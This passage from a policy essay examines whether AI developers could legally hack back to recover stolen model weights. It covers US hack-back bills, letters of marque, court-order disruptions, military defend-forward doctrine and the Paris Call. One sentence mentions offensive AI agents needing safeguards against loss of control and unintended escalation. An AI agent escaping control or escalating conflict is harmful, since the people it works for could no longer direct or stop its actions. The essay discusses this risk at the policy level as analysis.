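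Scholars of attribution have mostly focused on governments. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that attribution is partly a political judgment and depends on what is at stake. Evidence good enough for a critical report may therefore be far too weak to justify retaliation. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, proposed in 2020 that international law should require governments to support public accusations with enough evidence for others to check them. Mandiant would come close to meeting that standard if it applied to companies, but Anthropic's 2025 report would clearly fall short.

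Chinese security companies make accusations too. Qihoo 360, a large firm in Beijing, said in 2020 that the CIA had been hacking Chinese aviation companies and research institutions for eleven years. In 2022 it joined a state computer-virus center in accusing the NSA of breaking into a university in Xi'an. The Ministry of State Security later accused the NSA of attacking China's national time center with 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons". The ministry claimed to have evidence but included none in its post, according to Fortune (2025). Many Americans would assume that Qihoo 360 was speaking for its government, especially when it published jointly with a state agency, and Chinese officials have similar grounds for doubting that Mandiant acted alone.

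For a developer whose weights have been stolen, publishing an accusation is much safer than breaking into the thief's network, but it would achieve less than it did for Mandiant. Mandiant's report forced Unit 61398 to abandon servers it was still using to steal from other companies. A thief who already has the weights can take the machine offline and keep running the model. The accusation would also affect how Beijing interpreted anything the company did next. If Chinese investigators later found the company inside a government network, it could not plausibly say it thought it was chasing ordinary criminals, because it had already publicly blamed the Chinese state.

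## US bills to legalize private counter-hacking

Google and Mandiant worked under a law that forbids victims from entering a thief's computer without permission. Since 2017, several members of Congress have introduced bills to let victims or licensed privateers hack back. None has left committee. Lawmakers who wanted to act quickly after the theft of a frontier model would probably start from one of these bills.

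### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in October 2017 and reintroduced it, nearly unchanged, in June 2019. The later version, U.S. Congress' *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), begins by stating that the Justice Department prosecuted only 165 computer fraud cases in 2017. Graves proposed two main changes to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one for beacons and one for hack-back itself.

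Beacons would have become legal under federal law if their code started out on the defender's own computer and left it only because an intruder copied or removed it. A beacon could send back its location and other identifying data but could not destroy data, impair the essential functions of the intruder's machine or deliberately open a backdoor into it.

The bill offered a defense to prosecution for hack-back. Entering the attacker's computer would still have been an offense, but a defendant could have avoided conviction by showing that the entry was an "active cyber defense measure". The term covered only entry to gather information in order to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt continuing activity against the company's own network, or study the attacker's behavior to improve defenses. The defense would not have protected anyone from state or foreign prosecutors, and Americans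 whose computers a company entered could still have sued it.

The defense did not cover a company that recklessly caused physical injury or financial loss, endangered public health or safety, or caused lasting disruption to someone's internet connection. It also did not cover remote access to an intermediary's computer, though it allowed the reconnaissance there needed to find the source of the intrusion. The bill defined an intermediary's computer as one that the attacker used but did not own or mainly control. A company could therefore probably have entered a server the attacker had rented but not one the attacker had hijacked, and the two can look the same from outside. If the computer Google entered in Taiwan belonged to an unwitting business, Google would probably have had no defense under this bill either.

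The bill also put certain government computers off limits by citing parts of the existing act that protect American government systems and secrets. This exemption probably did not cover a foreign army's computers. Uren (2025), in *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, concludes that in practice the bill would have made everyone who attacks American companies a legitimate target, including the most capable state groups.

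It is unclear whether an AI developer could have deleted its stolen weights. The ban on destroying information covered only information "that does not belong to the victim", and a developer's own weights do belong to it. Press coverage in 2017 treated this as permission, with i360Gov reporting that companies could leave their own networks to "retrieve or destroy those stolen files". But an act that escaped the ban still had to meet the definition of a defensive measure, which covered only entry to gather information, and deleting a file does not gather information. The developer could have argued that deletion disrupted continuing activity against its network, but that would be hard to sustain if the thief was running the model on separate hardware and was no longer targeting the developer. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised the company to examine the file but not delete it.

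The defense also covered only victims of a "persistent" intrusion, so a theft that took one night might not qualify. If the thief had trained the model further, its weights would have changed, and it is unclear whether the altered file would still belong to the developer.

Before entering anyone else's computer, a company would have had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice, but it would not have needed the FBI's approval. The company would have had to name its target and explain how it would preserve evidence and avoid damaging intermediaries' computers. It could have asked for advice beforehand under an optional two-year pilot program. The legal defense would have expired after two years. This arrangement could have added to the risk of escalation because the FBI would have had little control over the operation, yet a foreign government that learned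 of the notice could have said that the US government knew about the intrusion in advance and let it happen.

In its findings, Graves's bill called for companies to use extreme caution to avoid an "escalatory cycle of cyber activity" and to be careful about foreign law. It also reserved these techniques for "qualified defenders" with high confidence in their attribution. None of this appeared in the operative clauses, so a company with poor evidence and inexperienced staff could have sent its notice and gone ahead.

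Congress took no action on the 2017 version. The 2019 version had 17 cosponsors, up from nine, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 3270 Introduced* (2019). It was sent to a House subcommittee on crime that June and went no further, according to LegiScan's *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*. Most bills end this way, and committees rarely explain why. Cooper and colleagues recall that officials at the NSA and the Justice Department were skeptical about the value of involving private companies. Uren blames the bill's breadth, arguing that it would have let almost any victim go after almost any attacker, with no practical way to prevent mistaken identity, escalation or interference with the government's own operations.

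In June 2021, Senators Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced a much more modest bill. *S. 2292* (2021) would have required the Department of Homeland Security to study whether to let companies take "proportional actions" against intruders. The department would have had 180 days to report, including on the effects on national security and foreign affairs, according to MeriTalk. Rapid7's *Hack Back Is Still Wack* (2021) opposed even the study. Neither senator sat on the committee that received the bill, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2292 Introduced* (2021), and the bill died there.

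### Letters of marque

More recent bills draw on Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", the licenses that once let privately owned ships attack and capture a foreign enemy's vessels and cargo. The United States last issued them in 1815. The Declaration of Paris outlawed privateering among the major powers in 1856, but the United States never signed it, as Market Realist's *Privateering in Cyberspace* notes. The declaration was about war at sea, so it would not clearly have covered attacks on computers even if the United States had signed it.

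A letter of marque would give a company a presidential commission, which the Graves bill did not offer. The commission would make the company's position much safer at home but less safe abroad, because the company could hardly claim to have acted alone.

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on August 15, 2025. The bill would let the president commission as many "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" as the president thinks necessary. Outside the United States, they could seize people and their property if the president judged that those people belonged to or conspired with a criminal enterprise involved in cybercrime and were responsible for aggression against the United States. The bill's definition of a criminal enterprise expressly includes a foreign government.

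The bill sets no qualifications for privateers, though they would have to post a bond in an amount set by the president. Despite the bill's title, the power it grants extends well beyond scam farms (compounds where criminal gangs run online fraud, often with forced labor) and beyond hacking. On its face, the text would let a private company abduct a foreign official. Uren noticed that the bill does not specify whether victims or privateers would keep any money recovered. Critics cited in heise online's *Cyber pirates* also found no mechanism for compensating innocent people.

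Schweikert's own description is much milder. The Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) describes "limited, targeted commissions" under federal oversight, and justifies them by citing the $16 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024. Apart from the bond and the president's instructions, little in the bill's text limits the commissions.

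Schweikert's bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which had taken no action by February 2026. PolicySoup's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* still lists it there. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Uren called it a "messaging bill", meant to make a political point. He also quoted a person familiar with talks between the government and industry, who said officials generally agreed not to apply a 200-year-old authority to cyberspace.

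Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced another such bill, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, on July 15, 2026, with a companion bill in the House from Tim Burchett of Tennessee. It is more detailed than Schweikert's bill. The president would have to designate each target and list it in a public registry. Privateers would have to post a bond and keep logs for at least five years, and they could not knowingly operate against Americans. The government could claim up to 15% of what they recovered to pay for bounties. Privateers could use malware, and nobody could sue them for anything their letter of marque expressly authorized, though Congress cannot bind foreign courts.

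Lee's bill would settle the question about deletion that Graves left open. Its permitted operations include "data recovery" and destroying information systems that belong to a designated target, so a letter could clearly authorize a company to retrieve its weights and wipe the thief's copy. But the president would first have to name the thief on a public list, which would take time and could alert the thief.

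*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mike Lee, quotes the senator describing the plan as "stealing from America's enemies at the direction of the President". A foreign government would need little more than that description to argue that a licensed company was working for the United States.

The bill is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Hardy (2026) writes in *Missed the Marque* that it was "going nowhere" when the White House issued a memorandum in August creating its own program for private cyber operations, based instead on law enforcement powers.

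A proposal that gives companies less freedom has advanced further in Congress. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with a pilot program in which contractors would break into foreign systems for Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. Contractors may currently supply the tools, but uniformed personnel do the hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). Under the pilot, contractors could gain and maintain access to systems but could not disrupt or destroy them. The military would direct the contractors, so a company whose model weights were stolen would gain no right to pursue them itself. The House would also have to agree to the program.

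The experts in Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) disagreed even about access alone. Herbert Lin of Stanford compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea without sending troops through. Kurt Sanger, a former Cyber Command lawyer, thought it was more like a minor trespass than a burglary, though he acknowledged that it went a step beyond gathering intelligence. Gary Brown, another former Cyber Command lawyer, warned that contractors who ran operations from their own systems could become legitimate military targets.

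To address the copying of AI models specifically, members of Congress proposed defensive measures. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the government's standards agency write guidance against distillation and bring companies together to improve their defenses.

### The arguments over hack-back

Supporters of hack-back usually argue first that the government has too few hackers. As Hardy relates, Uren argues that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while the NSA and Cyber Command have other priorities. Joshua Stiefel, co-chair of a commission on cyber forces, told Uren that Cyber Command's plate was "pretty full with nation state stuff". This is a good argument for private help against scammers, but a weaker one for stolen weights, because any agency would treat a rival state's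 theft of a frontier model as a top priority. A stronger argument for a developer would be that it could move faster, since its engineers know exactly what the stolen file looks like and may already be tracking it.

Supporters also say that foreign hackers face too few consequences. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and now chairs a policy group, argued this at a conference in August 2025. CyberScoop's *Google previews cyber ‘disruption unit’* quotes him calling it "laughable" to think that going on the offensive would escalate matters, given what adversaries already do. He asked what they could escalate to, beyond holding more hospitals to ransom, penetrating more utilities and stealing more intellectual property. He answered the objection that the United States has the most to lose by saying that other countries now depend on technology just as much.

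Alperovitch is right that restraint has not stopped the thefts. But a hostile state could do more than he lists. For example, a state that has penetrated a water utility can still turn the water off. He was also defending "thoughtful and careful" offense in general, and a company rushing to track down its stolen model would struggle to be thoughtful or careful.

The oldest objection is that private hackers may hit the wrong target. In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that a computer that seems to be attacking may itself be under someone else's control, which would make its owner another victim. Uren's answer is to limit private hackers to a list of approved targets, such as scam compounds. That would reduce mistakes against scammers, whom investigators can study for months. It would help much less with stolen model weights,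 because nobody can list the thief in advance, and a list drawn up overnight after the theft would be no more reliable than the company's own guess about who did it.

Graves also tried to protect innocent intermediaries by barring remote access to their machines. But stolen files usually pass through those machines, so a company that obeyed the rule would often have had to stop tracing a file at the first one. Asking the owner for permission first, as Mandiant did, could let the company continue, but it takes time.

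A company could also accidentally interfere with an operation by its own government. Dick Wilkinson, a technology executive, says in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Privateers* (2025) that official operations run a high risk of "tripping over other things" even after weeks or months of planning, and that coordinating privateers would be "just about impossible". If the NSA were already watching the thief's network, a developer that broke in could alert the thief, and the agency could lose its access. The usual reply is to authorize only a few companies and give them rules. John Keefe, a National Security Council official from 2022 to 2024, told the August conference that the government had discussed "narrow" letters of marque for companies it considered capable, with a focus on ransomware and Russia. Interference would be easier to avoid with fewer companies, but the government would still have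 to tell them which foreign networks to stay out of, which would reveal where its own hackers were.

Steptoe, a law firm, warns that foreign attacks in retaliation for private operations could also hit companies that took no part. A developer deciding whether to pursue its stolen weights would have little reason to consider the harm to a hospital or another AI company. This is a stronger argument for requiring government approval than any based on private hackers' skill, because only the government has to consider all the likely targets.

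CrowdStrike is more cautious than its co-founder. Drew Bagley, its counsel for privacy and cyber policy, says in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* (2026) that "unfettered hacking back" would have too many unintended consequences, and that companies should focus on spreading active defense as widely as possible. CrowdStrike could presumably sell offensive services if the law allowed them, so commercial interest does not explain his position well.

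More fundamentally, Schneier objects that hack-back is vigilantism. He argues that counterattacks are normal in war but are revenge in peacetime. People accused of crimes are entitled to a trial, and a company that strikes back punishes a suspect whom no court has convicted. Letters of marque would partly address this objection because the government would choose the targets, but neither Schweikert's nor Lee's proposal would give the accused a hearing before the privateers act.

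The charge also fits some acts better than others. A company that wrecks a suspect's servers is punishing someone, while one that copies a log to find its file is investigating, and one that deletes only its own weights is arguably taking back its property. Schneier's point about error applies to all three, because the owner of a wrongly searched server has suffered an intrusion whatever the company's motive.

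### Going to court instead

Companies already disrupt foreign hackers without breaking into their computers. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has done so for about 15 years. Typically, it sues the unknown operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, often for misusing Microsoft's trademarks. It then asks a judge to review the evidence and order the companies that manage the hackers' web addresses to transfer those addresses to Microsoft. When the hijacked computers next contact them for instructions, they reach Microsoft instead, which can identify the victims and help clean up their machines.

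Google announced a similar unit in August 2025. Sandra Joyce, a vice president in charge of its threat intelligence, said it would look for "legal and ethical disruption" options. The unit formally launched in March 2026. *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it 'offensive'* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it would get court orders against hackers' infrastructure, expose hacking groups and improve Google's products, but would not break into foreign networks. Joyce said that this was not hacking back, but *Google Sharpens Its Cyber Knife* (Uren, 2025) calls the unit "a sensible incremental step toward government-endorsed private-sector hacking". A suspicious foreign official could easily also see it as a step toward such hacking.

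The unit's methods can seriously damage a foreign business. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) identifies as a Chinese company. IPIDEA ran a network that routed traffic through other people's home devices, and criminals and state-backed hackers used it to hide their locations. Google got court orders to take down the web domains that controlled and advertised the network, and updated Android to protect affected phones. Lawfare cites a Wall Street Journal report that the action would cut more than nine million Android devices off from IPIDEA. In July Google and the FBI moved against another such network, NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that Google disabled the Google accounts NetNut was using to control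 its malware.

An American court order can also have effects abroad. Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, said a favorable ruling in the company's lawsuit against Lighthouse, a scam operation, would let Google ask other platforms to remove what they were hosting, according to Lawfare. A ruling also leaves a record, which Mandiant's secret monitoring did not. Once the court unseals the file, a foreign government can read what the company asked for and what the judge allowed. The order is an official American act, but it applies to companies within the court's reach rather than to a foreign government's machines.

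Court orders would help an AI developer most in the first hours after a theft. The hackers who robbed Google in 2009 sent its source code to servers in Texas, and a judge could have ordered the hosting company there to preserve the files and block access to them. Stolen weights might well pass through an American cloud provider too, and the provider might cooperate even before a judge issued an order. But Microsoft and Google can do so much against hackers partly because hackers depend on Windows, Android and Google accounts. A thief who has the weights doesn't depend on the developer in this way, and once the file reaches a data center in China, an American judge cannot order anyone there to return it.

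## The US military doctrine of "defend forward"

Since 2018, US military doctrine has been to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, outside US networks. Military hackers might be able to reach a data center in China, where an American court order cannot. A developer that broke into a foreign network to recover its model would be doing much the same thing as the military, and whoever discovered the intrusion would have good reason to suspect the military.

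### What changed in 2018

In March 2018 Cyber Command published a 12-page vision of what it called persistent engagement. Earlier policy had mostly treated a serious cyber attack as a rare event that the United States could deter by threatening punishment. Cyber Command now assumed that hostile states were at work in American networks every day, and that it had to contest those states continuously, including in their own networks. The National Security Archive (2018) quotes Richard Harknett, a political scientist whom the command had consulted, calling this "a significant evolution in cyber operations and strategic thinking".

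The Department of Defense (2018) adopted the idea in its cyber strategy that September, promising to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when the activity fell short of armed conflict. The department complained that China kept stealing sensitive information from American companies, a complaint that would also cover the theft of a frontier model. But the strategy focused the military's protection of private firms on critical infrastructure and defense contractors, so an AI developer could not have counted on the military's help.

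The same paragraph of the strategy also includes plans to collect intelligence and to prepare cyber capabilities for use in a crisis or war. A foreign official who read it would not know which of these purposes an American intrusion served.

President Trump also made cyber operations easier to approve. Under a 2012 order from President Obama, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and others reviewed each proposal, and the president made the final decision. In August 2018 Trump replaced that order with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the defense secretary approve operations. The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools* quotes a former Pentagon official, Aaron Hughes, who felt the old process had left the military "hamstrung for so many things we felt were benign". Christopher Painter, a former State Department official,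 wanted someone to keep checking whether an operation would harm intelligence collection, criminal investigations or diplomacy. A company that breaks into a foreign network on its own skips that check.

NSPM-13 is secret. According to Washington Post reporting quoted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), it speeds up approval for actions that fall below the "use of force" or would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. Even Congress waited more than 17 months to see the text, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Foreign governments therefore must guess its limits from what Cyber Command does.

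Congress removed a legal obstacle to secret military cyber operations. US law requires a formal presidential finding for covert action, meaning secret operations that the government intends to deny, but it exempts "traditional military activities". Chesney (2018), in *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA*, explains that some officials had apparently argued that secret cyber operations outside combat zones did not qualify for the exemption. As a result, the Pentagon had to limit itself to operations it could conduct openly, from computers traceable to it. Section 1632 of that year's defense act declared that secret military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities. The resulting statute, reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), also affirms that the military may operate where there are no hostilities, for purposes that include "preparation of the environment".

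Section 1642 authorized Cyber Command to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them was conducting a systematic and ongoing campaign of attacks on the United States. A single theft of model weights might not count as a campaign, though the government could argue that it was part of one. The defense secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of an operation meant to have effects outside a combat zone, but Chesney points out that nobody has to notify the public.

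Section 1632 makes private companies' position harder, although it does not mention them. Once the military could operate from machines that nobody could trace to it, an intrusion from an anonymous rented server might be Cyber Command's work, and a US government denial would do little to rule that out.

### From the Internet Research Agency to invited missions

The best-known early operation under the new rules targeted the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees had posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 election. In October 2018 The New York Times reported that Cyber Command was messaging individual Russian operatives to tell them it had identified them. The Washington Post later reported that the command cut off the agency's internet access on the day of the November midterm elections and kept it offline for about a day afterwards. Trump confirmed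 in 2020 that he had authorized the attack.

A Russian news outlet with ties to the agency, however, called the attack a failure. It said the Americans had damaged an office server and wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia. Each side had an interest in its own version. In any case, the effect was brief, and there is no public record of Russian retaliation.

The target was a private company that Washington considered an instrument of the Russian government because of its owner's ties to the Kremlin and the nature of its work. The US military attacked it on that basis. Moscow could apply the same reasoning to an American AI developer that sells to the Pentagon, especially if it caught the developer inside a Russian network.

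Hunt forward missions are the mildest part of the doctrine, because a foreign government invites the Americans in. A small team from Cyber Command works alongside the host's own specialists, looking for intruders and their tools. The Americans also learn about malware they may later encounter at home. Cyber Command has often posted samples on VirusTotal, a malware database owned by Google, so that anyone can defend against them. *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments* (Demarest, 2024) indicates how common the missions have become. One team worked in Ukraine in the weeks before Russia's 2022 invasion, and another went to Albania later that year after an Iranian attack on government systems.

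As in Mandiant's arrangement with the owners of hijacked servers, consent removes the need to break in. If a stolen model passed through a friendly country, the developer could ask the US government to seek an invitation from that country's government, but a government that had stolen the model would not offer one.

### Two operations against TrickBot

Russian-speaking criminals used TrickBot, a botnet of at least a million computers, to steal bank passwords and spread ransomware. In the fall of 2020, American officials feared that someone would use the botnet to disrupt the presidential election.

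On September 22, someone sent the infected computers a new configuration file. It listed their control server's address as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses for itself, so machines that accepted the file stopped receiving the criminals' orders. Someone did the same thing again on October 1. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported both incidents the next day, when it was not yet clear who was responsible. On October 9, The Washington Post attributed the operation to Cyber Command, citing anonymous US officials.

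Three days later Microsoft announced its own operation, based as usual on a lawsuit. A federal judge in Virginia had allowed the company and its partners, including security firms and telecommunications companies, to cut off the botnet's servers. The criminals set up new servers, and Microsoft went after those too. The company said that by October 18 it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had found.

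Cyber Command used the criminals' own channel to send commands to other people's computers. That would have been a crime for Microsoft, which instead worked through a judge and the companies that hosted the servers. A specialist with the configuration files and the court papers could tell the two operations apart. But for 17 days there had been no court papers and no named suspect, and the public evidence was consistent with a government, a rival gang or a company breaking the law. If Microsoft had announced its operation during that time, many people would probably have blamed it for the configuration files too.

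Press accounts treated the operations as separate, but a Russian official would have had to take that largely on trust. Having seen the American military and an American company attack the same network within three weeks, the official would naturally have guessed that they were coordinating. The same confusion could arise if a developer and Cyber Command both targeted a stolen model. Foreign officials might blame the developer for files that the military had wiped, or the US government for a clumsy search by the developer's engineers.

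TrickBot's operators recovered quickly. On October 28, US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent ransomware threat involving TrickBot, and one of the criminals urged attacks on American clinics in chats that later leaked. Criminals who used TrickBot had attacked hospitals before, and nobody has shown that this was revenge. If it was, hospitals suffered it rather than Cyber Command or Microsoft.

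### Whether constant contact leads to limits

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that constant cyber activity between states tends to stabilize rather than escalate. They reason that because networks are connected, a state cannot withdraw behind a border and wait. New weaknesses appear all the time, and a state that does not look for them leaves them to its rivals. A state can also gain a great deal by quietly exploiting them, for example by stealing designs, without forcing concessions from anyone. An attack that killed people would put those gains at risk because the victim might respond with military force.

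States therefore have good reason to compete hard while staying below that level. According to the theory, they gradually learn the limits by acting and watching how others respond, much as Cold War rivals learned to tolerate each other's spies. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", though nobody negotiates the agreement. On this view, defend forward makes conflict more predictable because it shows other states what Washington will not accept, while inaction would let them keep pushing the limits.

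The theory fits the doctrine well, unsurprisingly, since Harknett advised Cyber Command and Goldman worked there. Russia is not known to have retaliated in 2018, which is consistent with the theory, as is much of the incident data on other cyber operations. But states might also hold back because a particular operation did them little harm.

In 2019, Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, questioned the central assumption of persistent engagement, that pressure on an adversary makes it do less. The adversary might instead conclude that it needs to do more, as in the security dilemma. Healey thought the United States should watch for signs of this and be ready to change course. A 2018 article in The Cipher Brief made a similar criticism. It supported taking the fight to adversaries but said Cyber Command's vision ignored many of the risks, including those of operating in the networks of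 friendly countries.

That risk was familiar from 2016, when Cyber Command deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers around the world, some of them in allied countries. US agencies had argued fiercely beforehand over whether to warn the governments concerned. A developer that traced its stolen weights to a rented server in Germany would also have to decide whether to warn the German government, but without diplomats to advise it.

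In their 2020 article *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Robert Jervis argued that the effect of cyber operations depends on the circumstances. In calm periods they can release pressure by giving a leader a less dangerous way to respond to a provocation than a missile. In a crisis they may increase it. Many cyber weapons work best early and by surprise, and they may stop working once the other side finds the access they depend on, so both sides have a reason to strike first. An intrusion that would have been routine a month earlier can then look like the start of a war.

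This is a serious problem for applying the theory to stolen AI models. If officials believed that a model could give its holder a military advantage, the theft might itself create a crisis, and the developer would be entering the rival's networks in the middle of it. Cyber Command and its Russian and Chinese counterparts have had years to learn one another's habits, whereas a company that breaks in once has no record from which others could judge its intentions. The rival might take the intrusion as a sign that Cyber Command's intentions had changed.

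### How Moscow and Beijing describe the doctrine

Tacit limits require both sides to see each other's operations similarly. Moscow and Beijing do not describe American operations in their networks as defense. After The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the report pointed to the hypothetical possibility of a cyberwar against Russia. Trump denied the report. Three years later, Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, disclosed that the command had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. Russia's Foreign Ministry warned that the West was militarizing the information space and increasing the danger of a direct military clash.

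China's 2019 defense white paper grouped cyber forces with nuclear weapons and missile defense, and accused the United States of undermining "global strategic stability" by seeking additional capacity in all of them. Lyu Jinghua, a retired colonel in the Chinese army, analyzed the Pentagon's strategy in an October 2018 Lawfare article. She saw the change of wording from "active cyber defense" to "defending forward" as a move toward offense, and worried about its effect on relations between the two countries.

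Both governments hack American networks on a large scale, so their complaints are partly propaganda. They might privately accept limits that they would never admit to in public. But an official in either country who had to explain an American intrusion to a superior at short notice could take the word "attack" from the government's own statements.

### The 2026 strategy and the limits of offense

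President Biden's officials reviewed NSPM-13, according to PubK's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, but kept the previous administration's policy of defending forward. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) reported "a significant number" of operations under the policy since 2018.

On March 6, 2026, the White House released *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the national strategy of Trump's second administration. Its promise to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems" was familiar, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of its six pillars mirrored earlier policy. The strategy was new in tone, boasting of cyber operations during attacks on Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás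 Maduro, and warning that the United States would not confine its responses to cyberspace. The administration also promised to secure the AI models "that underpin U.S. leadership", which gives AI developers a better claim to the government's help than they had in 2018.

Another line promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary ...". American experts disagreed about what this meant. Emily Harding, in CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, thought it sounded much like support for hack-back and perhaps a step toward letters of marque. Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, read it as a promise of more government contracts and found the rules on hack-back unchanged. They were right about the law, but an official in Beijing could reasonably have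 read the line as Harding did.

Olsen and colleagues also note that the Pentagon generally counts an operation as offensive, whatever its purpose, if it takes place outside the networks that the government and its partners protect. By that standard, a developer that entered a thief's server only to look for its stolen file would be conducting an offensive operation.

Harding welcomed the strategy and wanted the government to go further. She argued that it should sometimes act before it is certain who is responsible, because a strong response could be worth the "relatively small risks of misattribution". Those risks may be small for a government that has many sources of intelligence and can apologize to another government, but they would be much larger for a company with a few hours of server logs. If other states adopted Harding's rule, they would also feel free to retaliate for a company's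 intrusion before they knew who was behind it.

A 2025 US law provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations over four years while cutting about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defense, according to IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back:' New US Cyber Strategy Tells Private Firms to Respond Aggressively* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, warned that rural hospitals and local governments would suffer some of the resulting retaliation.

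The military is also broadening the purpose of its cyber operations. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, said in September 2026 that they were now "an integrated tool" of warfare as well as a way to counter other hackers, as Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*. She described using them to deny data to an enemy before a physical attack. Under a new strategy, the Pentagon would plan them alongside airstrikes, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). This makes any American intrusion more alarming to discover, because someone who finds Cyber Command in a network now has to consider that an airstrike might follow, whereas in 2018 they could suppose it was after hackers.

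The White House wants to use AI agents to disrupt hostile networks as well as to defend American ones. Just Security warns that offensive agents would need safeguards against loss of control and unintended escalation.

More offensive cyber operations may achieve little against China. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who helped write Biden's national cybersecurity strategy, accepts in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that Cyber Command has had successes against the Islamic State, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs. But he thinks China is different because its networks are hard to enter and its hackers are easy to replace. Chinese systems filter foreign traffic and increasingly run on domestic technology, so each operation requires long preparation against a specific target. If the Americans disable one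 group's servers, another of the many contractors and agencies that support Chinese hacking takes over the work.

Ferren doubts that threats of cyber retaliation would work either. China steals technology to become self-sufficient and gains access to American infrastructure, as in the Volt Typhoon campaign, to prepare for war, and it considers both too important to give up. He thinks economic penalties might change its behavior, but he notes in *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* that, to protect trade talks, the administration paused planned sanctions over another Chinese hacking campaign.

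Ferren makes a strong case against expecting to wear China down. The case is weaker against a single operation to delete a stolen model, which could work even if China kept hacking. But the military would still need access to the right machine, and Ferren argues convincingly that such access is scarce. Sutton said that demand for cyber operations already "far exceeds" what her forces can supply. If Cyber Command did have a way into the data center, it might well prefer to save that access for a war rather than reveal it by deleting a file that the thief had probably copied.

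## The Paris Call, UN norms and the law of state responsibility

If Cyber Command deleted a stolen model from a data center in another country, the deletion would be an act of the United States, and that country could demand that the US government answer for it. International law would normally treat the same deletion as a private crime if the developer did it on its own initiative. The rules that separate these cases are fairly well settled. The voluntary commitments that governments and companies have made against private hack-back are newer and much weaker.

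### The Paris Call

France and Microsoft launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Hacking back* (2020). It is a declaration of nine principles that governments, companies and civil society groups can sign. Under the eighth, signatories agree to try to stop companies and other non-state actors from hacking back "for their own purposes or those of other non-State actors". The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, quotes this text in *Advancing cyber hygiene and speaking out on hack backs*.

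That wording does not rule out hacking on a government's behalf. A company under federal contract would serve the government's purposes, so the officials who hired it could say they had kept their promise. The alliance's guide for policymakers, *No Hacking Back* (2020), similarly defines hack-back as offensive action by companies "independent of governments", either to steal something back or to cause harm. A developer that broke in on its own to retrieve its weights would closely fit that definition.

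The alliance's members supported the principle but called it "fraught with ambiguity" on the Paris Call website. They wanted clearer limits on intent, authority and intrusiveness. They also worried that governments might apply the ban to penetration testing, in which a company hires hackers to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

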